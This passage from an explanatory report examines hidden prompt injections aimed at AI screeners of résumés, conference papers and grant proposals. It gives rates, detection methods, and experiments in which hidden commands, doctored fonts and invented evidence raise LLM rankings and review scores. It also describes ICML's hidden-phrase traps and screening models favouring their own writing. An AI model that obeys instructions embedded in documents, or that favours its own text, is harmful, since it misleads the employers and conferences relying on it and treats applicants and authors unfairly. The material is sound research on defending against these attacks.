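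Over those months the share fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. For the count to rise sevenfold, the number of résumés must have risen about 10.5-fold. For example, 1.5% of 10,000 résumés is 150, and 1.0% of 105,000 is 1,050. A product can grow that much by signing up more employers, even if applicants behave as before. The sevenfold figure may fairly describe hireEZ's workload, but it isn't evidence that the trick is becoming more common. In the longer dataset, the share rose in 2024 but had returned to its earlier level by late 2025.

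Other companies' estimates range from 0.01% to 10%, partly because they count different things. *RAPIDS* (Augey, Levy and Akdemir, 2026), a study by the job site Indeed, estimates that at least 0.01% of résumés contain injected instructions. In the hireEZ data, résumés with such instructions made up 9.5% of flagged résumés in one dataset and 4.3% in the other, or 0.11% and 0.04% of all résumés. The hireEZ rates are therefore four to eleven times Indeed's minimum of 0.01%, although the two companies' headline figures differ by a factor of a hundred.

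ManpowerGroup's figure of about 10% is harder to explain. It counts any hidden text, including innocent text, but the rules flagged hidden text in only about 2% of hireEZ's résumés, so a broader definition might raise hireEZ's figure from 1% to 2%, not to 10%. The 10% also covers only résumés scanned with a new AI system. Dodds (2025) reported in *Can AI ‘prompt-injections’ actually help you land a job interview?* that Max Leaming, ManpowerGroup's head of data science, put the overall rate at probably a "single digit percentage". Leaming also suspects that some of the text comes from recruiters and résumé-sending services, which earn money when a candidate succeeds. A staffing firm might receive more résumés from them than other employers do. None of this has been tested, and I'd trust the 1% more because its method is public.

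Surveys give a far higher number. In Greenhouse's *An AI Trust Crisis*, 41% of 1,200 American job seekers said they had used hidden text to get past AI filters. If that were true and 1% of résumés contained hidden text, those people would be using it in only about one application in 40. It seems more likely that many respondents thought the question included ordinary résumé tailoring.

### Does hidden text follow pay?

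If bigger payouts attract more attacks, hidden text should be more common among applicants for well-paid jobs. Zhang and colleagues had no pay data, so seniority, experience and field have to serve as proxies for pay.

The rates of flagged résumés don't show a clear pattern by seniority, education or field. Managers had the lowest rates, below both entry-level applicants and executives. Applicants with more than 20 years of experience, who tend to earn more, had a rate of about 0.8%. Applicants with master's degrees had a slightly higher rate than those with bachelor's degrees, while those with PhDs had about half the average rate, though that figure is based on 12 flagged résumés. Technology had the most cases because it had the most applicants, and its rates of 1.26% and 1.04% were close to the averages of the two datasets. Marketing and project management had higher rates in both.

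Greenhouse found higher rates in technology, cryptocurrency and cybersecurity jobs, according to Dodds. These jobs often pay well, but the people who apply for them are also more likely to know how a language model reads a document. That makes gaming the software easier for them, so the higher rates are weak evidence about the effect of pay.

Salary is also a poor measure of the payout, which depends on how much better off the job would make the applicant. An unemployed graduate may gain more from a modest job than a well-paid engineer gains from a slightly better one. This could explain why rates are high among both the most junior and the most senior applicants, but the hireEZ data are too coarse to show whether it does.

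### What injected text does to a ranking

Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether hidden text gets anyone an interview, but Baxi and colleagues tested its effect on rankings, using the pools of ten synthetic résumés described earlier. When only one résumé carried praise or a command, they compared its rank with and without the added text 100 times for each set-up, shuffling the résumés each time.

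When all ten candidates were equally qualified, praise raised a résumé's rank under DeepSeek-V3.2 in 86% of trials. The highest possible rate was 90%, because one résumé in ten started in first place and couldn't rise. Under GPT-4o-mini, praise raised the rank in 7% of trials, while a command raised it in 60%.

The paper says weaker candidates occasionally outranked stronger ones in the mixed pools of five stronger and five weaker candidates. That understates the effect of the command under DeepSeek-V3.2, where weaker candidates rose an average of 6.5 places. Each had only four other weaker candidates to overtake, so they must have passed an average of at least 2.5 stronger ones. GPT-4o-mini's average rise of 2.6 places could have come entirely from overtaking other weaker candidates.

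Much of the fall in the gain as more candidates inject is arithmetic. Suppose that every résumé with injected text beats every résumé without it. If *k* of the ten candidates inject, they fill the top *k* places, and their average place is (*k* + 1)/2. The average place is 5.5 when nobody injects, so the average gain is

**5.5 − (*k* + 1)/2 = (10 − *k*)/2**

That is 4.5 places for a single injector, 2.5 for each of five, and 1 for each of eight. The measured gain under DeepSeek-V3.2 was close to zero with eight injectors, so the injected text itself also seems to become less effective when most résumés contain it.

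But this measure understates the incentive to inject. It compares each injector with a pool in which nobody injects, while a real applicant can only decide whether to inject given what everyone else is doing. In the simple case above, if five others inject, an honest candidate finishes eighth on average but would finish between third and fourth by injecting too. That is a gain of 4.5 places, the same as for the first injector. In practice, the incentive probably does weaken as more candidates inject, because the injected text becomes less effective, but it weakens by less than the measured gain. The shrinking advantage in the earlier worked example therefore probably understates the incentive to inject in a crowded pool. The section on how attack volume grows with the payout covers the theory of such contests.

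The experiment used one job, one résumé template and years of experience as its only measure of quality. It also gave the models plain text, skipping the sorting step that may discard crude commands in a real system. Both models are old by late-2026 standards. Leaming told Dodds that the odds of success had been "okay" two years earlier and were now "incredibly slim". ManpowerGroup gains if applicants believe this claim. It is still plausible, because a company that finds hidden text can delete it before the résumé reaches the model.

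Mike Peditto, a recruiting consultant, told Dodds that an applicant would need to know in detail what the employer is looking for to fool a modern system, and that anyone who knows that could tailor the résumé openly.

### Cover letters that anyone can tailor

Open tailoring is legal, and AI has made it nearly effortless. Writing a cover letter for a particular job used to take time, and a capable applicant who wanted the job could write a good one more easily than a weak applicant could. Employers therefore had reason to treat a tailored letter as a sign of ability, which economists call a *costly signal*.

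In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) measured how much a customised letter was worth on Freelancer.com, where freelancers bid for small jobs with a price and a short letter. Before language models were widely used, a letter that was one standard deviation more customised (roughly the gap between an average letter and one in the top sixth) improved a freelancer's chances as much as cutting the price by $26. Bids in the study ranged from $30 to $250. More customised letters also predicted successful completion of the job, but they no longer did after language models spread.

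In April 2023 the site gave its higher-paying members a button that writes a tailored cover letter. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines 5.8 million bids from before and after the change, and measures tailoring by how closely a letter's wording matched the job post. Using the button raised tailoring by 1.3 standard deviations. Access to the button helped people who had written generic letters more than people who already wrote specific ones, so the letters became less useful for telling applicants apart.

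Employers quickly began to rely less on tailored letters. The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by 52%, with a larger drop among experienced employers. It also fell for letters written without the button, because employers couldn't tell which were which. As a result, people who still wrote their own letters got much less credit for it. The chance of a reply rose by only about 5% for people with access to the button, and that estimate did not hold up in every check.

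Employers turned instead to the site's reputation score, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. A reputation is harder to fake, but newcomers don't have one. It may also be a weak substitute, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could observe about a freelancer apart from the bid, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

They also simulated a market in which letters carry no information. Employers hired freelancers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Lower wages made up for weaker workers, so employers ended up about as well off as before, and most of the loss fell on able freelancers.

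Cui and colleagues found no change in total hiring, wages or completed jobs after the real button appeared. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the simulation, because applicants used the button for only 17% of letters, the data end five months after launch, and the same number of jobs can go to different people. The simulation is best read as an estimate of what happens if the signal disappears completely.

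Some of the signal may remain in how people use the tool. Most freelancers sent the AI's draft almost unchanged. A freelancer who spent longer than usual editing it was more likely to get an offer. This might be because editing improves the letter, or because people put more effort into jobs that suit them.

### Screeners that prefer their own writing

Using a chatbot to write a résumé can also help an applicant in a way unrelated to the job, if the screening model favors its own writing. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common and had several language models produce their own versions. The models then screened the résumés by choosing between versions. They strongly favored their own writing over the human original, even after the researchers controlled for content quality. On the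 study's measure of this bias, the major models scored between 67% and 82%.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumés with the screener's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote theirs without AI. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting. Preferences between different models' writing were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own text over other models' text, but GPT-4o did not always do so. An applicant who doesn't know which model an employer uses may therefore still gain from using a popular one.

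This kind of gaming needs no hidden text, and the applicant may not know it is happening. Many employers expect applicants to use AI, so they have little to punish. Changes to the screener can reduce the bias. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore where a résumé came from, or combined their votes with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own text. These changes cut the models' preference for their own writing over human writing by 17% to 63%. The models tested are from 2024 and early 2025, so the size of the bias in current screeners is uncertain.

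### The applicants' defence and the employers' reply

Applicants who hide text often argue that they are treating employers the way employers treat them. Tom Oliver, the British applicant who hid the white line, told *The New York Times* that no human was reviewing the applications, adding, "You just need that first chance." Others complained online about companies that screen with AI but forbid applicants to write with it, and some described rejections that a company employee later admitted were mistakes. In a survey of 2,950 job seekers in five countries, covered by HR Dive, only 18% said employers had clear policies on AI, and 57% wanted the law to require disclosure.

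Employers reply that they use software because they can't read every résumé. Peditto gives the example of a job with 500 applicants, 50 of them good. The company won't interview all 50, so many good people will be turned down whether a person or a program does the sorting. Natalie Park, the recruiter who finds hidden text almost every week, wants candidates "who are presenting themselves honestly".

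The complaint that screening software is unaccountable is often fair, but it doesn't justify hidden commands or invented skills. When one applicant moves up a ranking, another moves down, and that person is usually facing the same software. The complaint is a better defence for an applicant who hides a keyword for a skill they really have, though they could just as well list the skill in visible text.

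Automatic rejection can penalize applicants who hid nothing. Tianlong Chen, who co-wrote the hireEZ study, notes in Kingery that some applicants may have used templates without knowing that they contained hidden text. Detectors also make mistakes, and false flags can outnumber correct ones when attacks are rare. The best version of Indeed's detector caught 165 of 168 real attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of 1,777 harmless résumés. At those rates, if one résumé in 10,000 contained an instruction, a million résumés would produce about 98 correct flags and 1,700 false ones. The true share of false flags is probably lower, because the harmless résumés in that test may have been unusually hard to classify and one in 10,000 is a minimum. Even so, a flag is a reason for somebody to check the text but is not enough to reject an applicant.

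Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* (2026) advises employers who find an injection to stop the affected process, keep the evidence and work out what the AI recommended because of it. Louis Taylor, the recruiter who found Oliver's white line, phoned Oliver about it and got "a bit of an apology, a bit of a laugh".

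## Research papers with hidden text for AI reviewers

AI researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, while researchers in most sciences publish mainly in journals. Three of the largest AI conferences are ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems). *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that put the influence of AI conferences close to that of many leading journals. An accepted paper helps its authors get jobs, promotions and grants. Some institutions also pay cash bonuses for publications (see the section on how attack volume grows with the payout).

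The reviewers are other researchers, many of whom have papers of their own under review. In its 2026 round, ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, about four each. Many of them use a language model for some of this work. Naddaf reported in *Nature* that Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, classed about 21% of the ICLR reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half. Pangram has a commercial interest in high figures, but *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also reports a *Nature* survey in which more than half of researchers said they used AI tools in peer review, often against the rules.

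Hidden text helps an author only if a reviewer gives the paper to a language model and keeps what it writes. Suppose that 21% of reviews are fully AI-written and that reviewers decide independently. A paper with four reviews then has a 61% chance of getting at least one fully AI-written review, but only a 0.2% chance that all four are. If hidden text raises one of the four scores by 3 points, the average rises by 0.75. That could decide a borderline case, but it would seldom get a paper accepted if the other three reviewers disliked it.

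### The hidden prompts of July 2025

In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that 17 preprints (papers that authors post online without waiting for peer review) contained instructions to AI reviewers in white or microscopic text. The authors worked in Asia, North America and Europe. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for typical phrases and found 18 such papers, all on arXiv, the preprint site that most computer scientists use. The same searches of four sites for other fields found none. Lin sorted the prompts into four types:

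- Ten told the model to write only a positive review, and two of these also told it not to mention weaknesses.
- Three told it to recommend acceptance and supplied the reasons, such as the paper's novelty.
- Two combined these commands.
- Three gave a detailed outline of the review, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

The outlines are the most deceptive, because a review with a few small criticisms looks more like a real one. All 18 prompts are instruction injection, whereas most of the hidden text in the hireEZ résumés was data injection. Lin's method may explain part of that difference, because a search for typical commands can't find a hidden list of invented merits.

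Seven of the prompts were identical. Lin takes this as a sign that authors copied from one another, as job applicants did. In *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, the statistician Andrew Gelman traced the idea to a Twitter post from November 2024 and a paper from the following month. Both described the trick to warn people about it.

One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the hidden text as a trap for "lazy reviewers" who use AI where the rules forbid it. Lin objects that a real trap would use a neutral instruction, or one that makes the review obviously wrong, such as telling the model to review a different paper. All 18 prompts instead helped the author. They would also have made poor traps, because a glowing review could just as well come from a human. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) reports a neutral trap in one preprint, whose hidden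 text asked the model to include an unusual phrase and otherwise leave the review unchanged.

ICML had already chosen its papers for 2025 when the organisers learned that some contained hidden prompts for AI reviewers. They called this scientific misconduct in ICML's *Publication Ethics*, even though the conference had banned reviewers from using language models to write their reviews. They argued that an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty even if the reviewer isn't supposed to take bribes. The ruling depends on intent, because ICML accepts hidden prompts that are meant to detect AI use. An author could therefore claim that detection was the purpose, though that is hard to believe of a prompt that asks for praise. The organisers rejected none of the papers they caught, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. Instead, the organisers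 contacted the authors and reported them to ICML's board.

In the first abstract, from July 2025, Lin called the practice a new form of research misconduct. In the published version, Lin calls it a "questionable research practice", a lesser charge that doesn't require proof of intent and allows for authors who copied the text naively. Conferences, meanwhile, have become stricter. ICLR classed hidden instructions as misconduct for 2026, according to Li and colleagues, and NeurIPS now prohibits them.

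### How common the practice is

The 18 papers Lin found are a minimum, because a web search finds only papers whose public copies contain the hidden text. An author can include the text in the version sent to reviewers and delete it before publication.

Some authors probably removed hidden text from their papers between submission and publication. Murray's program looks for passages that resemble commands to a model, then checks them against an image of the page, much as the image-based résumé detector does. It found the hidden text in all 113 real documents Murray had collected as examples. But when Murray ran it on the published versions of 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, it flagged only three, all false alarms. ICML's organisers had found "a handful" of cases in the submitted versions of the accepted papers.

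If a handful means about five, the rate among accepted papers was roughly 0.15%. It may have been higher among rejected papers, since researchers with weak papers have less to lose. Gelman has urged the conferences to scan all their submissions and count the cases, which outsiders can't do.

ICLR rejected 779 submissions in 2026, about 4% of the total, for breaking its rules on procedure or content. At most 779 were therefore rejected for hidden prompts, and probably far fewer, since ICLR had also promised to reject papers that used a language model extensively without disclosing it.

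### What hidden text does to a review

The crude prompts of 2025 may have achieved little. Collu and colleagues (2025), in *Publish to Perish*, put one of them into papers and had GPT-4o review each paper five times. The reviews still included weaknesses, which the prompt had said to leave out, and the ratings were high with or without the prompt. Lin found that hidden prompts had no effect when the person using the model explicitly asked for critical comments.

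More careful attacks did better. Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised average scores from 5.34 to 7.99. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) used 1,000 papers from ICLR 2024 and found that simple white text made some models recommend accepting every paper. *Give a Positive Review Only* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of attack on 100 ICLR papers and three AI reviewers. One used a fixed command, and the other used a command that software rewrote repeatedly based on a practice reviewer's responses. According to the summary in *ChatGPT: Excellent Paper! Accept It* (Gharami, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), the fixed command raised scores significantly, and the rewritten one brought them close to the maximum within a few rounds. A simple detector reduced the success rate, but attackers who adapted to it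 could still get past it.

Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested 15 kinds of hidden text on 13 models in *When Reject Turns into Accept*. They added the text in tiny white type to the last page of each paper, converted the file to plain text as a reviewing tool would, and asked each model for seven scores with a maximum total of 35. A total above 20 counted as acceptance. The eight open models, which anyone can download, reviewed up to 200 papers, and the five commercial models reviewed 50.

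The largest increase was in Mistral Small, an open model with 22 billion parameters, where one kind of hidden text raised the share of papers accepted by 86 percentage points. Model size explained little of the difference in vulnerability. Qwen3, with 30 billion parameters, barely responded to most of the attacks, while Gemma 3, with 27 billion, was among the most vulnerable. Among the commercial models, the largest increase was 13 points, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the 15 attacks increased the share of papers GPT-5 accepted.

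In May 2026 Li and colleagues published a larger test with newer models. They had 12 models each review 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025, with and without a hidden command to be positive. They hid the command with a doctored font. A font assigns a shape to each character code, so changing it can make a command look like a copyright notice on the page, while software that reads the codes still receives the command.

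The team then took the papers that a model had scored below 8 out of 10 without the command and counted how many rose to 8 or more with it. The table gives the results for seven of the models, and its last column shows how highly each one scored papers without the command.

| Model | Released | Pushed to 8+, NeurIPS 2022 | Pushed to 8+, ICLR 2023 | Pushed to 8+, ICLR 2025 | ICLR 2025 papers already at 8+ |
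|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 94% | 92% | 26% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 69% | 71% | 65% | 86% |
| GPT-5-mini | August 2025 | 8% | 8% | 7% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 0% | 8% | 4% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | March 2026 | 68% | 47% | 25% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.3% | 5% | 0.4% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 63% | 71% | 63% | 86% |

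OpenAI's models became much harder to manipulate between 2024 and 2026. Google's small models did not between June 2025 and May 2026, so a newer model isn't necessarily more resistant. GPT-5.4 is also a strict reviewer, so most papers would need a large increase to reach a score of 8. But strictness doesn't fully explain its resistance, because the hidden command raised its score by any amount for only 7% to 13% of the low-scoring papers.

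The last column shows a bigger problem, which is that some of these reviewers give too many high scores even without hidden text. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave 86% of the ICLR 2025 sample an 8 or better without it. The sample was balanced across four outcomes, so about a quarter of its papers were ones that ICLR had rejected. Even if every accepted paper scored 8 or better, at least four in ten of the rejected papers must have done so too. If papers already at 8 or better stay there, the hidden command raises the total from 86% to about 95%. An author has little need to attack this model, and a conference that relied on its scores would learn little about which papers were good.

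The command's wording and position also affect how well it works. With Gemini 3 Flash and the ICLR 2023 papers, moving the command raised the share of papers pushed to a score of 8 or more to as high as 87%, and the most effective wording controlled the result almost completely. Repeating the command didn't reliably help. The main results use one wording in one position, so they understate what an attacker could do by trying several of each.

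Li and colleagues tested no model released after May 2026, and most of their models were small, cheap versions. A reviewer who pays for one of the best models of late 2026 is probably harder to fool. But Teo and colleagues, who compared complete AI reviewing systems in an October 2026 study, report that these systems remain vulnerable to manipulation.

### Papers that need no hidden text

Conferences can remove most hidden text. Murray's method also detects doctored fonts. It took an average of 68 seconds per ICML paper on a laptop, so checking 19,525 submissions would take one laptop about 15 days. At the measured false-alarm rate, someone would have to check about 18 wrongly flagged papers by hand.

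Authors can also try to influence AI reviewers with text that everyone can see. The NeurIPS (2026) handbook strictly prohibits prompt injection, but describes a "gray zone" in which authors adjust their wording so that a language model will review the paper favourably. It asks reviewers to watch for this, partly to protect authors who "wrote their papers for people and not for machines".

Some of the adjustments would make papers worse. Li and colleagues cite a finding that language models are 4.5 times as likely as human reviewers to repeat limitations that the authors disclosed. Deleting the paragraph on limitations may therefore lead to a milder AI review. NeurIPS tells its reviewers to reward openness about limitations, but a model that repeats them as criticisms penalizes it. Models also criticize unclear writing less than people do. The share of criticisms about clarity was 20 percentage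 points lower for GPT-5-mini than for human reviewers. Several models put more emphasis than human reviewers on missing details needed to repeat the work. Authors who write for such a model have a reason to add technical detail, which may help some readers, but little reason to explain their work well.

Gharami and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who gave one AI reviewer altered and unaltered versions of ICLR 2025 papers. Small changes to the framing, or to how confident the text sounded, measurably shifted the scores even though the research stayed the same. The experiment used only one model, so it can't show how general the effect is.

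The tests by Sahoo and colleagues also bear on visible text, because a model that reads extracted text receives the same words whether or not a person can see them. Some of their hidden passages gave no instructions and only made claims in the paper's favour. Passages that imitated evidence increased acceptances by 61 percentage points for Mistral Small and 69 for Gemma 3. Invented evidence works better than invented praise, at least on weaker models. A claim that a workshop had unanimously praised the paper lowered GPT-5's total score by about 1 point out of 35.

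A paper doesn't always need to contain research to be accepted. Thirty of the 200 documents in that study were blank conference templates, with headings and formatting instructions but no scientific content. When Mistral Small's acceptance rate rose by 86 percentage points, it was accepting nearly everything, probably including some of the templates. The templates are a severe but unrealistic test of a reviewer's judgement, since any person who opened the file would notice that it was blank.

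Teo and colleagues built a subtler test by planting errors in real papers. A language model first mapped each paper as a network of claims, methods and evidence. The researchers chose points at different distances from the main claim, replaced the text there with a statement that contradicted the rest of the paper, and produced a new PDF. They turned 257 papers into 1,164 altered versions, each with one contradiction. A second model, OpenAI's o3, judged whether each AI review identified the error.

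The reviewing systems caught more of the contradictions close to a paper's main claim, which are the ones that matter most. The team, most of whom work at Sakana AI, report strong results for their own system, which reads the paper in several passes before writing. The test is probably easier than real reviewing. When people checked 50 of the contradictions, they judged that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, so a system could spot these without understanding the science. But o3 missed about 13% of the correct detections in a check of its accuracy, which makes the systems look slightly worse than they are.

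A consistency check won't catch a competent fraud. If an author invents an experiment and reports 91% accuracy in the abstract, the results table and the conclusion, there is no contradiction to find. Human reviewers are in much the same position, because they rarely repeat experiments, and NeurIPS doesn't even require them to read the supplementary material. Somebody has to run the code or examine the raw data to catch such a fraud.

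Fabricating results is riskier in one way than hiding a prompt. An author can delete a hidden prompt after the reviews come in, but invented results stay in print under the author's name, and other researchers may try to build on them. This risk should deter people who expect a long career in the field more than those who need one publication to get a job.

Authors would have more reason to write for an AI reviewer if conferences adopted an official one. AAAI, another large AI conference, began giving every submission an AI review alongside the human ones for its 2026 meeting. The AI reviews contain no scores, which limits what an author can gain by influencing them. But authors would all be writing for the same system, so a trick that worked on one paper would probably work on others, as with résumé screeners.

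### Conferences that hide text from reviewers

In 2026, conferences started to use hidden text themselves. ICML let reviewers choose between Policy A, which banned language models, and Policy B, which allowed them for understanding a paper and polishing a review. Authors could require Policy A for their own papers, but any of them who also reviewed then had to be willing to follow it too, according to ICML's *Intro LLM Policy*. Reviewers who strongly preferred Policy B did not have to work under Policy A.

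*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers enforced the ban. They drew two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000, then hid an instruction in the PDF telling any language model to use both in its review. The chance of drawing any particular pair is less than one in ten billion, so a human reviewer would almost never use both by accident. People checked every flagged review, partly in case the reviewer had found the instruction and was only reporting it. The organisers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of making even one false accusation in the whole conference.

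The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of all reviews at the conference, written by 506 reviewers. The share among Policy A reviews must have been higher, because the organisers acted only on those. In tests, most leading models obeyed the instruction more than 80% of the time, which suggests that at most about 1,000 Policy A reviews came straight from a model that had read the PDF. The trap can't detect reviewers who rewrote the model's text or removed the instruction, and it was public knowledge for almost the entire review period. As the organisers acknowledge, the trap measures careless cheating.

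ICML deleted the flagged reviews and removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. Every submission had to come with a nominated, qualified reviewer, and the heaviest penalty was to reject the submission if that person broke the ban. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of 398 reviewers. This penalty did not affect the other 108 reviewers who broke the ban, because no submission depended on them.

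Losing their own paper deters reviewers much more than having a review deleted. Reviewers with good papers have more to lose than those with hopeless ones, so this penalty, unlike rejecting a job applicant caught cheating, should work well on the people whose judgement a conference most wants. It also punishes co-authors who may have known nothing about the review. That gives them a reason to choose their nominee carefully, but is harsh on a student whose supervisor cheated.

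NeurIPS used hidden prompts later in the year, under rules that gave reviewers less choice than ICML's. Its handbook set out a planned experiment in which each reviewer could use a supplied model on some papers and no model on others. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) covers the reaction. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, saw the hidden instruction after converting a paper to a Word document and initially rejected the paper, assuming that its authors had planted it. He withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper and reading about it on Reddit. The organisers told reviewers who wrote to them not to penalise individual papers, but a reviewer who didn't write to them could have marked down an innocent author.

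ICML's design looks safer than what reviewers described at NeurIPS. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing. The phrases it was meant to elicit included "The claims of the paper", and people write phrases like that unprompted. The organisers would need several of them together, or other evidence, to accuse anyone fairly. They declined to give details, saying that publicity would make the method less effective.

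More broadly, Auer objects that setting a trap presumes bad faith and that a conference can't build a healthy culture by "treating your reviewers as suspects". Atito argues that reviewers get too much of the blame for peer review's problems because they are its most visible part. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University, who led the effort at ICML and shared the method with NeurIPS, reports "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of reviews copied from a chatbot.

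The complaint is weaker at ICML, where reviewers could ask for the policy that allowed AI and the people caught had broken an explicit promise not to use it. Authors also had to trust their reviewers, and some had asked for reviewers who would not use a model. Atito's point is harder to answer, because catching 506 people does not reduce the workload that tempts reviewers to cheat.

The traps may stop working, because they rely on the same weakness as the authors' attacks. In both cases, a model mistakes text in a document for an instruction from its user. In 2026, leading models still obeyed hidden requests to include an odd phrase, although some had mostly stopped obeying demands for praise, perhaps because the odd phrase looks more innocent. If models learned to ignore every instruction in a paper, conferences would be protected from dishonest authors but could no longer use the traps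 to catch dishonest reviewers.

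## Grant applications and AI triage

Unlike a research paper, a grant application describes work that the applicant still hopes to do. Reviewers have no results to check, so they judge the idea, the plan and the people, and a language model can make the idea and the plan read better. The median award from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees most of Britain's public research funding, was £300,000 in the year to March 2026. The money pays for research, but a researcher's job or promotion may depend on winning it.

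### More applications, and several reasons for them

The European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research, received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants for early-career researchers, up from 4,807 in the previous round. According to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), which summarises a report in *Nature*, up to 373 grants are available and the projected success rate is about 4.8%, down from 8.8%.

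AI writing tools improved between the two rounds, but the ERC also doubled its eligibility window, from 2 to 7 years past the PhD to anywhere up to 10 years. If potential applicants were spread evenly over those years and equally likely to apply, this change alone would have doubled applications, but they rose by only 60%. The real spread is surely uneven, since recent PhD graduates have little to show a panel. Applications from outside the EU also rose. The ERC could remove the effect of the wider window by counting only applicants 2 to 7 years past their PhD in both rounds, though that count would still include the growth from outside the EU.

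The success rate fell partly because fewer grants are available in 2027. The 2026 call funded about 423 of its 4,807 applicants (8.8%), which is 50 more than the 2027 maximum. If the 2027 call also funded 423, its success rate would be 5.5%.

Applications to UKRI grew from 16,355 in 2017–18 to 29,927 in 2024–25, according to UKRI (2025). Its figures show that awards rose by 3%, from 5,522 to 5,667, while the share of assessed applications that won fell from 36% to 19% because UKRI assessed twice as many. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* states that the number of grants UKRI funds has halved in seven years, but UKRI's figures show that the success rate almost halved, not the number of grants.

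Innovate UK, the part of UKRI that funds businesses, accounted for 53% of those applications in 2024–25, so most did not come from academics. Over the period, the number of organisations leading an application tripled from 3,938 to 11,736, while the average number of applications each led fell from 4.2 to 2.6. This suggests that the growth came more from many small new entrants than from the same applicants sending more, although the average could hide a rise at individual universities. One likely cause is Innovate UK's 2019 change in strategy, three years before ChatGPT, towards small firms that might grow fast.

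Newer figures point to a different cause again. UKRI's *Statistical Publication*, which runs to March 2026, leaves out ineligible business applications and programmes that UKRI manages for other bodies, so its counts are lower and don't line up with the older ones. Within the new series, the recent change looks like this:

| Year | Applications assessed | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
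| 2023–24 | 28,177 | 7,606 | 27% |
| 2025–26 | 19,082 | 3,567 | 19% |

The number of applications assessed fell by a third while AI writing tools kept improving. Awards fell by more than half, so the success rate dropped despite the smaller pool. If UKRI had made as many awards as in 2023–24, about 40% of applications would have succeeded. UKRI attributes the drop to budget decisions, including committing less money up front and pausing some funding calls. Nobody can apply to a paused call, so AI may still have had an effect on applications, but the fall shows that a funder's own decisions can outweigh any such effect.

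Data from many funders is better evidence of an AI effect. The Research on Research Institute (RoRI) studies how science is funded. According to its *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*, applications to 12 funders around the world rose by 57% between ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and late 2025. A rule change at one funder can't explain a rise that large across 12 funders. Tighter funding might, because it affects many researchers at once. Salmon (2026), in *the challenges of grant assessment reform*, attributes some of the competition for UKRI grants to fewer opportunities in some areas and more pressure on researchers to win those that remain.

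None of these totals records how people wrote their applications, so they can't show how much of the growth is due to AI. They also can't show whether the extra proposals are worse. A rise in good proposals from people who used to lack the time to apply would overload reviewers as much as mass submission would.

### Proposals written with AI

Chatbots help researchers write or polish grant applications. Geraint Rees, a vice-provost at University College London, expects researchers to move on to AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. An agent "will go off and write the application and submit it for you", he said in Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*. Submitting another application would then take no extra effort or money.

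Zero is probably too low, because a job applicant can send a résumé to anyone, but many funders accept proposals only from people employed at eligible institutions, and often require the institution's signature as well. Those requirements limit how many applications one person can send, however easy they are to write. James Wilsdon, who runs RoRI and wrote with Rees about the problem, is more pessimistic. In Grove's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*, he predicts that reviewers will use the same agents as applicants, and that the system will collapse unless funders find new ways to manage demand and judge quality.

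AI agents can learn from a researcher's papers, the funder's criteria and past winning applications. Agents that imitate past winners should produce similar proposals, and there is a little evidence that this already happens. AcademicJobs' *The Growing Tide of AI in UK Grant Proposals* mentions a study in which AI-assisted bids were less distinct than others but more fundable. This is a second-hand summary on a jobs site, so it deserves little weight. Even if the pattern is real, it could arise because well-supported researchers, who win more often anyway, adopted AI first.

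If the writing itself causes the advantage, AI may be helping reviewers see the merit of good ideas that applicants would have explained badly, which would make the scores more accurate. Or it may be moving projects towards whatever the panel funded last time, which would raise scores without improving the research. This would resemble the ranking contests in which authors copied the previous round's winner, and it would leave funders with a narrower set of projects to choose from.

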